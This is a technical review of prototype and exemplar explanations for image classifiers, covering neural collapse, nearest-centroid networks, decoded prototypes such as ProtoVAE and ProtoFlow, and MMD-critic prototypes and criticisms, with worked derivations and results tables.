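An exemplar theorist would probably say that the comparison was unfair to exemplar models. In laboratory experiments, researchers control which instances a person has seen. Here, the stored instances were 1,000 test photographs per category, used in place of all the cats or trucks a person has seen in their life. The quadratic prototype model also had separate feature weights for each category, which Battleday and colleagues did not give the exemplar model because it would have taken too much computation. They found that penalising models for extra parameters changed little, but this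 doesn't show how a more flexible exemplar model would have done.

A tie is also compatible with exemplar theory, since a sum over instances can imitate a centre when the instances are close together. Stored instances can also explain what an average cannot, such as how people recognise a particular dog they have met before. A defender of prototypes could answer that ten comparisons are a simpler explanation than 10,000 if both predict the same choices. CIFAR-10H probably can't settle this. Most of its photographs are easy, and the hard ones are often hard because they are tiny, so people's uncertainty about the hard ones partly reflects missing detail rather than the shape of the category.

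In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) addressed the complaint about borrowed features by having networks learn features and category centres together, so that each theory had features that suited it. They trained the networks only on ordinary labels, with one centre per category, one per training image (5,000 per category), or some number in between. They then compared the networks' probabilities with the human answers in CIFAR-10H. The table shows the average error (lower is better) over ten training runs for two types of network.

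| | All-CNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One centre per category | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Several centres per category | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| One centre per training image | 0.57 | 0.74 |

In All-CNN, about ten centres per category matched human uncertainty best, and about 25 gave the highest accuracy. Singh and colleagues conclude that a middle ground between prototypes and exemplars may describe people best. The evidence is mixed, because several centres were no better than one in ResNet, and the results for several centres use whichever number of centres worked best. But ten centres is plausible for categories that contain many breeds, poses and viewpoints.

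## Does a trained classifier have one centre per class?

An ordinary image network ends in a linear classifier, which stores one list of weights for each class and no prototypes. This layer is closely related to the nearest-centre rule, and late in training the two can become almost identical. Many networks may therefore already have one centre per class, although nobody designed them that way. This does not necessarily mean that their classes have prototypes.

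### Why the nearest-centre rule is linear

As Snell and colleagues proved, the nearest-centre rule with squared distance is a linear classifier. To see why, write $z = f(x)$ for the feature vector of a new photograph and multiply out its squared distance to a class centre:

$$\|z-\mu_c\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\mu_c^\top z + \|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ depends only on the photograph. It adds the same amount to every class's distance, so leaving it out cannot change which class is nearest. Reversing the sign of the rest turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

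$$s_c(z) = 2\mu_c^\top z - \|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The points where two classes have equal scores form a flat boundary halfway between the two centres, at right angles to the line that joins them.

The last layer of an ordinary network computes $w_c^\top z + b_c$, and training can set $w_c$ and $b_c$ to whatever values reduce mistakes. Because $w_c$ doesn't have to match the class mean, the boundary can shift or tilt away from halfway between the class means. With two classes, any flat boundary still lies halfway between a point on one side and its mirror image on the other, but there are infinitely many such pairs, and neither point in a pair has to lie near the features of a photograph.

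### Two clusters on a line

Suppose feature space is a line and class A has two equally large clusters, at −3 (dogs facing left) and 3 (dogs facing right), so its mean is 0. Class B has a single cluster, at either 4 or 0.

| | B at 4 | B at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | Half of A wrong | No decision, because both means are 0 |
| Best single threshold | All correct | Half of A wrong |
| Two centres for A, one for B | All correct | All correct |

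When B is at 4, the right-facing dogs are 3 away from A's mean and only 1 away from B's, so the nearest-mean rule assigns them to B. A linear classifier avoids this mistake by moving the threshold from 2 to 3.5. When B is at 0, A lies on both sides of it, so no single threshold works and A needs two centres.

A deep network can instead change the features, as in the earlier example of the lawn and sofa dogs. If it replaces each position with its distance from 0, both clusters of A move to 3, while B stays at 4 or at 0, and a single centre for A classifies everything correctly. However, left-facing and right-facing dogs now share the value 3, so the centre no longer indicates which way a dog faces.

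### Neural collapse

Real networks tend to do much the same, as Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Researchers often continue training after a network labels practically all its training images correctly, because the training loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident. Four things happen in this late phase:

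1. The feature vectors of a class's training images converge on the class centre.
2. The class centres spread out evenly. Measured from the mean of all the centres, they have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle, whose cosine is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
3. The weights $w_c$ line up with the class centres, apart from a common scale.
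4. The network gives each image the label of the nearest class centre.

The derivation above helps to explain the last two properties. If all the centres have the same length, $\|\mu_c\|^2$ is the same for every class and drops out of the score. This leaves the product of the centre and the feature vector, which is the form that the last layer computes. Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the last two if the last layer is optimal for its features, under either of two common training objectives.

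Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They tracked how far the training images of a class spread compared with the distances between classes. This relative spread kept shrinking well after the networks had stopped making training errors. The conditions probably favoured collapse, since the networks trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data without random crops or flips, so every pass used exactly the same images. For ImageNet, the researchers also kept only 600 images per class.

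Papyan and colleagues report the fourth property for test images. As training continues, the share of test images that the network labels differently from the nearest training centre falls towards zero. But the label can be wrong even when the two match. On ImageNet, the ResNet finished with a test accuracy of 64%, although it labelled nearly all its training images correctly. If its labels always matched those of the nearest centre, 36% of the test images were closer to another class's centre than to their own.

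### New photographs do not collapse

An explanation usually concerns a new photograph, so what happens to test images matters more than what happens to training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured both with the ratio

$$V = \frac{\text{average of } \|f(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\|^2 \text{ over images}}{\text{average of } \|\mu_c-\mu\|^2 \text{ over classes}},$$

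where $y_i$ is the class of image $i$ and $\mu$ is the mean of all the class centres. Complete collapse means $V=0$. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $V$ fell to about zero on the training images but not on the test images, even when Hui and colleagues computed the centres from the test images themselves.

They found the same gap on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. The test images did not collapse in any setting, and on some datasets even the training images kept a noticeable spread. None of the five datasets is as varied as ImageNet, so ImageNet's test photographs are unlikely to collapse more fully.

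Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) reported that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this work does not meet their definition, which requires the spread to vanish for a training set of any fixed size if training continues for long enough. That standard is very strict, and the two results conflict less than they seem to. When Hui and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images moved closer to their centres, so more data seems to reduce the spread of new images without removing it.

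### Classifying by class means on purpose

If a network's weights end up at the class means anyway, it could use the means from the start. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, replacing the learned weights with running averages of each class's feature vectors and training only the rest of the network. On CIFAR-100, three types of network reached about the same accuracy with class means as with learned weights.

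An older reason for using class means is that they make it cheap to add a class. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues stressed this advantage in 2013, in *Distance-based image classification*. *Online Open World Recognition* (2016) describes the general method, which learns a matrix $W$ from a large set of classes and measures the distance

$$\|Wz - W\mu_c\|^2 .$$

The matrix can stretch the features that separate classes and shrink the others. The term $\|Wz\|^2$ is again the same for every class, so the classifier remains linear. One can add a class by computing its mean, without changing $W$. In the version that learns from a stream of images, the mean of a new class starts as the feature vector of its first image. That image defines a centre even though nobody has checked whether it is a good example of the class.

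### One centre against four

*Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares one centre per class with several on ImageNet. Its network has no linear last layer. During training, the network clusters each class's feature vectors into $K$ groups and stores each group's mean as a centre. It assigns a new photograph the class of the nearest centre, and training adjusts the features to make this rule work. With $K=1$, this is the plain nearest-centre rule. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with a ResNet-101.

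| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One centre per class | 77.31% |
| Two centres per class | 77.54% |
| Three centres per class | 77.68% |
| Four centres per class | 77.80% |
| Ordinary linear classifier | 77.52% |

Going from one centre to four raises accuracy by 0.49 percentage points, or about 245 of the 50,000 validation photographs, and removes about 2% of the errors. This gain is too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a single centre is "far from enough" to capture how the images of a class are distributed. Changing a technical setting had just as large an effect: when they made the four centres follow the changing features more slowly than in their best setup, accuracy dropped to 77.31%, the same as with one centre.

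The effect could still be real, since accuracy rises with every added centre. It might also continue beyond four, where the researchers ran out of memory. But their table gives one result per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between repeated training runs.

Their criticism of an earlier network, DeepNCM (2018), has a similar problem. They write that DeepNCM represents each class by a single mean, fails to capture complex classes and gives weak results even on small datasets. Yet their own network with a single mean per class comes within 0.21 points of an ordinary classifier on ImageNet, so the single mean is probably not the cause of DeepNCM's weak results.

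The same table doesn't show that class prototypes exist either, even though one centre does almost as well as four. The network with one centre learned its features under that rule, so training favoured features that bring different-looking photographs together.

The clustering method also divides each class into groups of roughly equal size. With four centres per class, each group holds about a quarter of the photographs, so if only one photograph in fifty shows a dog from behind, those photographs cannot form their own group. The centres therefore need not match the subclasses a person would name.

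Wang and colleagues also tested projection. They trained a ResNet-50 version for 90 passes with four means per class, replaced each mean with its closest training image, and trained for another 10 passes. Accuracy was 76.37%, compared with 76.49% when the centres remained means and 76.20% for an ordinary classifier. The result supports using real photographs in a classifier's computation, but it is weaker evidence that those photographs represent their classes. If the training images of a class lie close together in feature space, many of them could replace the mean with little loss of accuracy, including some that look nothing like most of the class.

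### Centres placed before training

*The Fixed Sub-Center* (Zhang, Gong and Wu, 2022) reports somewhat larger gains from using several centres per class. It tests a ResNet-50 with an ordinary last layer, with SoftTriple (an earlier method that learns several centres per class), and with the paper's own method.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | SoftTriple | Fixed centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 81.18% | 81.52% | 82.45% |
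| Stanford Cars | 89.96% | 91.58% | 92.28% |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 80.13% | 80.66% | 81.73% |
| Caltech-256 | 66.21% | 67.18% | 67.76% |

They argue that learned centres of the same class drift together during training until they overlap, much as the car prototypes of Li and colleagues became nearly alike without the $R_2$ term. They therefore draw four centres per class at random before training and keep them fixed, so the network must learn features that bring the photographs to these centres. An extra penalty keeps photographs close to their centre, but on Mini-ImageNet most of the gain remained without it.

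Zhang, Gong and Wu ran the comparison themselves, so their method's lead over SoftTriple calls for some caution. The more interesting result is that random centres work at all. Their positions were set without using the photographs, so they cannot reflect subclasses found in the data, although training may later gather similar photographs around the same centre.

Zhang and Gong (2024), in *Generating Multi-Center Classifier via Conditional Gaussian Distribution*, sample two extra centres around each class's weight vector during training and discard them at test time. The finished network therefore has one weight vector per class, like any linear classifier. On ImageNet, this method raised the accuracy of ten networks by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The benefit seems to come from training with a less rigid target, and the finished network keeps it without the extra centres.

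### From a centre to a prototype

A class can have a centre in feature space without having a prototype, because training produces a centre for almost any set of images that share a label. The clearest evidence comes from *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), in which Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and automobile with frog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, as Papyan and colleagues would predict. The class "airplane or dog" had a centre that the network could use to classify images, but no single picture is representative of both airplanes and dogs.

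They also ran the opposite experiment, splitting each class at random into two labels. Late in training, the features moved towards 20 clusters, even though the two halves of a class did not differ systematically. Yang and colleagues add that Zhu and colleagues (2021) found further support in an experiment with random labels. So a centre largely reflects how the images were labelled, and is very little evidence that they have anything in common.

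A defender of prototypes could point to an earlier stage of training, when the features formed ten clusters that matched the original classes, whether Yang and colleagues supplied five labels or 20. The labels cannot explain these clusters, so something in the images must. This is much better evidence that cats and ships are natural groups, at least for this kind of network. But family resemblance can hold a group together even if no member looks like the rest.

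Collapse also weakens the link between distance and resemblance. If the centres are equally far apart, the centre for dogs is as far from the centre for cats as from the centre for trucks. Equal spacing requires at least $C-1$ features for $C$ classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which is enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with only two features, too few for equal spacing, on automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up next to each other. When the researchers forced them to opposite sides, accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% for the other arrangements. Networks learn that cats resemble dogs, but fully collapsed centres would no longer show it.

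### What remains of the subclasses

Complete collapse would also erase every difference within a class. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns only to tell animals from objects. If the network mapped every new photograph to one of two points, a later classifier working from those points could name only one class for each, so its accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes could not exceed 20%.

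Real networks keep more than that. In the experiment with merged labels, each of the five clusters contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes, even after 1,000 passes through the data. To measure how much information remained, Yang and colleagues split each merged class in two with a clustering algorithm, then used the resulting groups as labels to train a new linear classifier on the same features. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The method requires specifying in advance that each merged class has two parts.

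This is an easy case because airplanes and dogs look very different. The subclasses of a natural class are usually more similar, and the result is weaker for them. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each containing five narrower classes. Within one category of vehicles, the features separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. Within the invertebrates, they mixed crabs with lobsters. When the researchers formed the 20 categories at random instead, the features separated the narrower classes much better.

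Dog breeds probably differ from each other more as crabs differ from lobsters than as airplanes differ from dogs. None of these experiments tested for clusters by pose or background, which account for most of the variation in ImageNet photographs. The type of network matters too, since Yang and colleagues found the smaller clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

Collapse also seems to make a network worse at learning subclasses later. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10, saved it at several stages, and retrained each saved version to distinguish all eight classes. The versions with more collapse on the training images were less accurate after retraining. A similar experiment with odd and even digits from MNIST gave the same result.

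The remaining differences within a class are small compared with the distances between classes, so they rarely affect which centre is nearest. A classifier can therefore encode the difference between photographs of a bus and a bicycle, correctly label both as vehicles, and still explain both with the same class centre.

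## Can one image stand for a whole class?

Researchers can show a class centre by decoding it into an image or by finding a real photograph with a similar feature vector. A third method skips the centre and synthesises an image to maximise the classifier's score for the class. The three methods can produce very different pictures of the same class.

### Decoding prototypes with ProtoVAE

ProtoVAE, the model of Gautam and colleagues, has a decoder that turns prototypes into pictures, like the digit network of Li and colleagues. The main difference is that its autoencoder is variational, which means that it encodes an image as a small cloud of vectors instead of a single vector. It classifies an image in three steps:

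1. The encoder outputs a mean vector $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the network draws a vector $z$ at random from the normal distribution they define.
2. The network computes the similarity between $z$ and every prototype $\phi$.
3. A linear layer multiplies the similarities by learned weights to score the classes.

The similarity is

$$\text{sim}(z,\phi)=\log\frac{\|z-\phi\|^2+1}{\|z-\phi\|^2+\epsilon},$$

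where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 when $z$ lies exactly on the prototype, 0.69 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.10 at a squared distance of 10. Only very close prototypes count for much.

Meanwhile, the decoder rebuilds the image from $z$.

Training minimises three terms. The first penalises wrong labels. The second keeps the prototypes of a class apart by pushing them towards right angles to each other, measured from their mean. The third combines the squared error of the rebuilt image with a penalty that draws each image's cloud towards the prototypes of its class, most strongly towards the most similar ones. When Gautam and colleagues removed the second term on MNIST, the prototypes of each class collapsed towards its centre. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%, which suggests that one prototype per digit is almost enough to label digits.

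ProtoVAE was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network with the same encoder, scoring 99.4% against 99.2% on MNIST with five prototypes per class, and 84.6% against 83.9% on CIFAR-10 with ten. The MNIST prototypes are clear enough to show that some people write a 2 with a flat base and others with a rounded one. The CIFAR-10 prototypes are much blurrier. For a version with three prototypes per class, Gautam and colleagues concede that the automobile prototypes are hard to recognize as cars.

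### Why decoded photographs are blurry

The blur follows from training the decoder on squared error. Suppose $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ all have the same code. The decoder has to return one picture $g$ for all of them, with a total error of $\sum_i\|x_i-g\|^2$. The error is smallest where its derivative, $-2\sum_i(x_i-g)$, is zero, which gives

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i .$$

The picture with the lowest squared error is therefore the average of the images. In the earlier six-pixel photographs of a black dog on snow, the dog is on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest. If the code does not record the dog's position and the decoder always draws the dog on the left, the squared error is 0 for half of the photographs and 4 for the others, or 2 on average. If the decoder instead draws the average, which has a grey dog on each side, the error is 1 for every photograph.

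In a variational autoencoder, the codes of different images overlap without being identical. If $q_i(z)$ is the density of image $i$'s cloud at $z$, the best output is a weighted average:

$$g^*(z)=\frac{\sum_i q_i(z)\,x_i}{\sum_i q_i(z)} .$$

Training pulls the latent distributions of a class's images towards the class's prototypes. Many distributions overlap there, so a decoded prototype is roughly the average of the training images encoded nearby. This average is usually clearer than that of the whole class, because images encoded close together tend to look alike. For example, the training images closest to one of ProtoVAE's dog prototypes all show white dogs on darker backgrounds.

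Gautam and colleagues consider the blur a strength because it reflects the variation in a group of images, which a single sharp photograph does not show. Some of ProtoVAE's prototypes support this view. Photographs of house numbers often include neighbouring digits, but the prototypes show only the digit that belongs to the class, probably because the neighbours differ and average out. In the prototypes for photographs of faces, the background is blurry while hair and skin colour stay clear.

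A blurry region in a prototype can still matter to the classifier. A car's wheels may be blurry because their position varies between photographs, even if the network relies on them, and a blue sky may be clear simply because most photographs of airplanes have one. ProtoVAE's decoder also rebuilds individual CIFAR-10 test photographs less crisply than digits or drawings, so some of the blur comes from the decoder's limits. A viewer can't distinguish this blur from that caused by variation within the class.

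### Mixtures and invertible networks

Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, tested ProtoVAE on two classes that each lack a common look by relabelling MNIST's digits as "odd" or "even". They used unequal numbers of each digit and 20 prototypes in total. Most of the prototypes decoded to abstract shapes. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the prototypes had moved to the far ends of the two classes, where they separate odd from even well but have few images near them. If so, a decoded prototype can fail by lying far from the images as well as by averaging them.

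Their own model fits a mixture of normal distributions to the codes of the whole dataset and decodes the centre of each distribution into a prototype. In the odd-even test, its prototypes included all ten digits. On CIFAR-10, the average squared pixel error between a photograph and its prototype was 0.0031, compared with 0.0042 for ProtoVAE. The lower error doesn't prove that people would see a closer likeness, because a blurry average also does well on this measure. The model also doesn't assign prototypes to classes in advance, and one prototype may represent several classes. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the requirement for class prototypes.

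The decoder can be made exact. In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues use a normalising flow, a network that can run in reverse without error, so every vector corresponds to exactly one image. Each prototype in their model, ProtoFlow, is a normal distribution instead of a point. One can decode the distribution's mean or vectors drawn from it at random.

| Model | What it decodes | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
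|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoVAE | Prototypes assigned to classes | 99.4% | 84.6% |
| ProtoGMVAE | Centres of a mixture shared by all classes | 99.1% | 82.0% |
| ProtoFlow | Means and samples of distributions | 99.4% | 91.5% |

ProtoFlow is more accurate than ProtoVAE on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is uneven because ProtoFlow started from weights trained on ImageNet and ProtoVAE's small encoder did not. The pictures decoded from ProtoFlow's prototypes are more informative than its accuracy. Carmichael and colleagues trained the model with and without a penalty for classifying two altered copies of a photograph differently. With the penalty, the prototypes' means decoded to fairly clear pictures, but random samples from the same prototypes were mostly noise. Without it, the samples looked like real members of the class, but the means were blurry and uninformative. The researchers conclude that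 a single point can be very misleading.

Part of the reason is probably geometric. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If 3,072 numbers vary independently around their means with a standard deviation of 1, a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ units from the centre, and almost none lie close to it. In ProtoFlow, the training images were roughly 65 to 95 units from the nearest prototype mean. Even a perfect decoder can therefore only show what the network generates at a prototype mean, where there are no photographs.

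### Showing a real photograph

A real photograph avoids both blur and noise. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) presents KMEx, a simple method that works with any trained network. KMEx removes the network's last layer, clusters the feature vectors of each class with k-means, and uses the mean of each cluster as a prototype. It then assigns an image to the class of the nearest prototype and shows the training image closest to that prototype as the explanation.

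With one group per class, this image is also a medoid if distances are squared. Write $f_i$ for the feature vector of training image $i$ and $\mu_c$ for the class centre. The total squared distance from image $j$ to the other members is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,c}\|f_j-f_i\|^2 = n_c\|f_j-\mu_c\|^2+\sum_{i\,\in\,c}\|f_i-\mu_c\|^2 .$$

The last sum is the same for every $j$, so the image with the smallest total is the one nearest the centre. Choosing a medoid therefore selects the same photograph as projecting the class centre, though the two methods may select different photographs with ordinary distances.

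KMEx reduces accuracy only slightly. With five prototypes per class, it reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.6% for the original ResNet-34. Gautam and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes, starting from one per class, and report that this hardly affected accuracy.

However, KMEx computes with the mean rather than the displayed photograph, a practice Gautam and colleagues had criticised in other models. They now defend it by arguing that k-means is unlikely to place a prototype far from the data. That is reasonable for small, compact groups, but a mean can still fall in a gap in the data, as with the lawn and sofa dogs.

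Projection avoids this problem, but the ProtoVAE paper suggests that it lowers accuracy. ProtoPNet, which uses projection, scored 67.8% on CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to a shortage of training images that represent their class well. But ProtoPNet scored 84.9%, close to the ordinary network's score, in the KMEx experiments, which used a larger, pretrained encoder and prototypes for whole images. Projection probably wasn't the main cause of the lower score in the ProtoVAE paper.

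Projection can also select a poor picture even when the classifier is accurate. On a set of simple drawings, ProtoPNet used one uninformative image for five of its ten lion prototypes and a second image for the other five.

Even a well-chosen photograph has a particular background and pose, and nothing in it shows whether they matter to the network. Carmichael and colleagues give the example of a blue jay, where the prototype might stand for the blue colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers. Suppose that five properties of a photograph might matter: breed, colour, pose, background and viewpoint. The network could have relied on any of $2^5-1=31$ combinations. If it relied only on properties that the prototype shares with the new photograph, three combinations are possible when they share two properties, and all 31 are possible when they share all five. The closest matches therefore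 look the most convincing but give the least information about which properties the network used.

A heat map can narrow this down by marking the pixels that contributed most to the similarity. For a bird photograph, Gautam and colleagues found that the map covered the head, beak and eyes, but also part of the sky. Without the map, a viewer would probably have credited the match to the bird alone. The map gives only the location, so it can't show whether the network responded to the colour of the head or its shape.

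### Synthesising an image for the class

Another option is to ask what input the network would score highest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman describe such a method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) and call the resulting artificial image "representative of a class of interest". Methods of this kind start from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the class score $S_c$, usually with a penalty $R$ on unnatural images:

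$$x_c^*=\arg\max_x\big[S_c(x)-\lambda R(x)\big].$$

An image can score highly for a class without being representative of it, as the earlier example of dogs and cats on a line shows. The dogs lie between 0 and 10 with a mean of 4.4, and the cats have a mean of 30. Under the nearest-mean rule, the dog score exceeds the cat score by $880.64-51.2z$ at position $z$. This lead is about 655 at the dog mean and 6,001 at $-100$, which is 100 units from the nearest dog. Maximising the lead produces a caricature that is as unlike a cat as possible, and only the penalty keeps it near real dogs.

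Real networks have the same weakness. *Deep saliency* (He and Pugeault, 2018) describes work from 2015 that generated patterns which a network confidently assigned to a class. The 2015 work described such networks as easily fooled.

Representing a class with a single synthetic image also assumes that the class has one look. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) gives the example of the "grocery store" unit, which has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. Nguyen's method synthesises a separate image for each kind of picture that activates a unit, and the paper shows eight for this one. These images have more natural colours and a more coherent layout than earlier visualisations, which suggests that the earlier ones looked strange partly because they combined several views in one picture.

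Generative models such as ProtoFlow reduce the caricature problem because they learn how images are distributed as well as how classes differ. Under a normal distribution, an image's likelihood falls as its vector moves away from the centre in any direction, so being extremely unlike a cat does not make an image more likely. Such a model can also generate many fairly realistic images, but each has one pose and one background, like a photograph, so better image quality does not make any of them a class prototype.

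### A single image as a reference point

Perhaps a class prototype doesn't need to look like the members of its class, just as a landmark can help people find a house without looking like it. A photograph of a greyhound could serve as a fixed point in feature space, and the explanation could be that the sleeping spaniel is close to that point and far from the reference points for cats and trucks.

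This defence does well on some requirements for an explanation. If the network uses projection, it computes with the photograph's features, and anyone can see the photograph. A good reference point also represents its class in Bien and Tibshirani's sense, at least in feature space. The high accuracy of classifiers with one centre per class suggests that such points often exist.

Under this defence, the prototype no longer has to resemble the image being classified, and without that resemblance very little of the explanation is left. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, define an explanation as something people can understand that accurately reflects the model. The spaniel's distance to the greyhound is accurate, but a person can't see why the two are close. Landmarks work because people understand distances on the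 ground, but they don't understand distances in feature space in the same way.

With one image per class, the image shown also depends only on the predicted label, so every photograph classified as "dog" comes with the same greyhound. Unless the explanation includes a distance or a heat map, it adds nothing about the particular decision beyond the label.

Common measures of explanation quality would miss this. Bodria and colleagues describe a test of stability that compares the explanation $e_x$ of an image $x$ with the explanations of similar images $x'$:

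$$L_x=\max_{x'}\frac{\|e_x-e_{x'}\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

If the similar images all get the same label, they all get the same prototype, so $L_x$ is 0, which is perfect stability. An explanation can get this score simply by staying the same within a class.

The defence would also justify absurd prototypes. Yang and colleagues merged airplanes and dogs into one class. By this defence, a photograph of an airplane near the centre of that class would be a valid reference point for a dog, and the network could classify dogs correctly by their distance to it.

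A reference image is more useful for inspecting a model than for explaining a decision. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoVAE to label photographs of faces as male or female. Its accuracy was 98.2%, but one of the 20 male prototypes looked out of place. They found that it lay among the female images in feature space, possibly because it helped the network recognise men with long hair.

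## Do several prototypes or individual training images explain better than one?

Suppose a "car" class has 100 photographs: 60 from the side, 30 from the front and 10 of the interior. If two photographs look alike only when they show the same view, a single class prototype can resemble at most 60 of them.

| Images chosen | Photographs that resemble the nearest chosen image |
|---|---|
| One front view | 30 |
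| One side view | 60 |
| One side view and one front view | 90 |
| One of each view | 100 |

Three images are enough only because the example compares photographs by viewpoint alone. Suppose the photographs of each view are split evenly among the ten combinations of two colours and five backgrounds, and two photographs look alike only if they share the same view, colour and background. There are now 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 kinds of photograph. The best single image resembles 6 photographs (counting itself), and covering the whole class takes 30 images. Ten of those images are interiors, each of which represents only itself, so they are instances rather than prototypes.

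Some researchers assume that a varied class needs several prototypes. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, keep several per class for medical endoscopy images because a single centre is "a poor summary of a visually diverse class". They tried between 5 and 15 prototypes per class, so their results don't show how well a single prototype would have worked. Extra centres barely improved accuracy on ImageNet, but they might still improve explanations.

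### Prototypes and criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, a method that summarises a dataset with two sets of real images, prototypes and "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

The method needs a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two images are. The usual choice is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. For $n$ images and a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes, MMD-critic tries to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

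$$\text{MMD}^2(S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second lowers the measure when prototypes are similar to many images, and the third raises it when prototypes are similar to each other. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes it for a single class, the greedy search starts with an empty list and adds whichever image lowers the measure most.

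For the 100 car photographs, let $k$ be 1 for two photographs of the same view and 0 otherwise. The measure is then the sum of the squared differences between each view's share of the class and its share of the prototypes. With one side view as the only prototype, it is $(0.6-1)^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.26$. The table gives its value after each possible addition.

| | Add a side view | Add a front view | Add an interior | Choice |
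|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 0.260 | 0.860 | 1.260 | Side |
| Second prototype | 0.260 | 0.060 | 0.260 | Front |
| Third prototype | 0.016 | 0.216 | 0.127 | Side |

The third prototype is a second side view. Two side views and one front view match the proportions of the class better than one side view, one front view and one interior would, but they leave the ten interiors unrepresented. Matching proportions is therefore a different goal from covering as many photographs as possible.

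Criticisms fill this gap. For every image $x$, the method compares its average similarity to the whole dataset with its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j).$$

With the three prototypes above, $g$ is −0.07 for side views, −0.03 for front views and 0.10 for interiors. MMD-critic selects images where $g$ is far from zero in either direction, so the first criticism is an interior. A further term favors variety, which makes near-identical criticisms less likely.

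Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, gives conditions under which the greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. One sufficient condition is that the similarity between any two different images is at most $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$ of an image's similarity to itself. For 100 images, that is about one millionth. Under a similarity function that meets this condition, different images have almost no similarity to each other, so the function is of little use for finding typical ones. The search may still work well without the guarantee, and in the car example it finds the best possible three images.

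### Digits, dogs and a pilot study

Kim and colleagues first tested MMD-critic on handwritten digits from US postal codes. They gave each test digit the label of its nearest prototype, then compared the error rate with the rates for medoids and for Bien and Tibshirani's method. MMD-critic did about as well or better, and its first few prototypes reduced the error especially quickly. The prototypes showed common ways of writing each digit, and the criticisms showed unusual ones.

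MMD-critic was also run on ImageNet photographs of dog breeds, using feature vectors from a trained network instead of pixels. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In a similar demonstration on CIFAR-10, Bodria and colleagues found that the criticisms for airplanes showed white backgrounds or unusual shapes. They conclude that most airplanes in the dataset are passenger planes in the sky, which is a fair use of the method. They also write that the sky is important for the plane. If they mean that a classifier uses the sky, this does not follow, because MMD-critic compares images with each other and never examines a classifier's decision.

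Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study with four men. In each question, the participants saw pictures from six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose which group a new picture belonged to. They saw either 100 pictures per group or one of three smaller, equally sized selections.

| Pictures shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
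| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random pictures | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 pictures per group | 56% | 1.86 |

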